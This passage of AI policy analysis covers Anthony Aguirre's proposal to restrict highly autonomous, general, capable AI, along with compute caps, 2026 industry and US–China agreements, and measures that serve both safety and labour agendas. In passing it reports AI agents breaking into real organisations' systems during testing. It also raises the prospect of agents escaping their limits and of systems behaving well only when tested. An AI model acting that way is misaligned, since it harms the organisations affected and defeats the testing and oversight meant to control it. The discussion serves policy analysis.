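People who share Bostrom's fear want researchers to learn how to control a system before anyone builds it. Governments can pay for that research, but it helps only if it finishes in time, so its supporters often want to slow the development of AI capabilities as well. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes how a government might do this without giving up most of AI's benefits.

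Aguirre classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is extremely capable but can do nothing else. Aguirre would allow developers to keep building such tools, and to build systems with two of the properties if they took much more care. He would prohibit systems that combine all three to a high degree, which includes full AGI and superintelligence.

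He expects to lose little. He argues that physicists don't need an artificial physicist because they can do better physics themselves with good tools. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer, but thinks nearly everyone would still benefit later. The exceptions are the people who would die while they waited, and Bostrom's recent paper focuses on their interests.

Aguirre's proposal shows that Searle's two subjects need not compete. Aguirre takes superintelligence as seriously as Bostrom does, and concludes that people should keep working with intermediate tools in order to preserve human control. Acemoglu and his colleagues think AGI is distant, but they want much the same kind of tool because they want to preserve the value of human skill.

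The proposal has its own classification problem. The agents that companies already sell are fairly general, fairly capable and able to work for hours without help, so a law would have to specify how much of each property is too much. Aguirre relies partly on caps on computing power, which regulators can measure more easily than intelligence. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, the same computers could do work that would have required 27 times as many three years earlier. A regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to hold capability steady, while the computers needed to break the rule became cheaper and easier to hide.

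Aguirre would also require guarantees for autonomous systems. A developer would have to state the probability of a failure and justify it, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. The probability would have to be very small, because if agents carry out a million tasks a day and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of letting an agent escape its limits, one will escape every day on average. He hopes mathematical proof can provide such assurance, but so far people can prove only simple properties of quite short programs.

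Even so, regulators have an easier task here than officials who try to identify pro-worker technology. Regulators can test a system's capabilities before its release, whereas its effect on wages appears only after thousands of firms have adopted it. They would lose this advantage if a system behaved well only during tests, which Bostrom fears could happen.

A mistake would also do much more harm. O'Shaughnessy warns that requiring a licence to train an advanced model would make it hard for small firms and open-source developers to compete. A strict cap might deprive people of useful tools for decades if superintelligence is 50 years away, but an official who waits for proof may be too late if it is three years away. Forecasts can't yet rule out either case, which favours rules that tighten when tests reveal specific dangerous abilities over a permanent cap set today.

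A limit in one country would also do little if developers elsewhere ignored it. Aguirre recommends security features built into chips, which would let governments monitor the largest collections of computers. He argues that a race between the United States and China would only decide which country first got a system that neither could control. That is a good reason for both to stop if both believe it, but a government that expects to control the system would still want to win.

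### What governments and companies did in 2026

Either government could see a reason for controls without believing in superintelligence. In 2026, AI agents well short of superintelligence broke into real organisations' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. METR reported the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic disclosed those by its own.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Neither company committed to slowing down. A company can't safely do that alone, whereas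 it can accept evaluators without falling behind its rivals.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on superintelligence at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, like the commitments that O'Shaughnessy criticised three years earlier, and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor could still make it more useful than a promise alone, provided the auditor can see the most capable systems before release and publish the findings.

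The United States and China also agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced regular discussions and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue, according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The incident channel may be more useful than the discussions at first, because the two governments can warn each other about an escaped agent without agreeing on what superintelligence is or when it will come.

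All three steps belong mainly to the superintelligence agenda, and none of them limits capability by law. Policy on work has developed separately. Brookings says American states are leading it, and sorts the options into "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers' and workers' choices, "buffers" such as a stronger safety net, and longer-term "shifts". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson first proposed pro-worker AI in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*. In July 2026, Acemoglu was still calling for a change of direction in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026).

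### Measures that both views support

A government that can't decide between the two agendas could start with measures that serve both.

| Measure | Reason if AI stays intermediate | Reason if superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Hire AI specialists into government | To buy and regulate AI well | To judge companies' claims about safety |
| Let outsiders test AI systems | To learn where people must check the work | To discover dangerous abilities before release |
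| Make important software more secure | To limit fraud and sabotage | To make escape and takeover harder |
| Strengthen income support | To help people whose work loses value | To prepare for much faster job losses |
| Pay people whose work trains AI | To protect the value of expertise | To share wealth that would otherwise go to a few companies |

Both sides explicitly support several of these steps. Acemoglu and his colleagues want a federal office of AI experts to advise other agencies, and Baum complained in 2016 that governments had too few such experts. Aguirre expects a great deal of job loss even if governments prohibit AGI, so he recommends some form of universal income or assets. He and Acemoglu's team want AI companies to pay the people whose work they use as training data. Governments would have good reason to take these steps even if one of the two views turned out to be wrong.

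Hiring specialists is probably the best first step, because the other measures depend on them. The two agendas also compete most directly for these people. Private companies pay AI experts very well, and a government with only ten can't assign all of them to both test advanced models and advise schools on software. Hiring more would ease this conflict in a way that asking either side to talk less would not.

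Elsewhere the two agendas require opposite policies. Acemoglu and his colleagues want stronger competition law, so that new firms can offer alternatives to automation. Amodei wants competitors to coordinate how fast they develop AI. Such agreements are normally suspect under competition law because companies can use them to keep prices high. A narrow exemption for safety agreements might satisfy both agendas, but somebody would have to check that the companies were delaying only what was dangerous. Freely available models create a similar conflict. They give small firms and public bodies an alternative to the largest companies, but, as Aguirre points out, anyone who downloads one can usually remove its safeguards.
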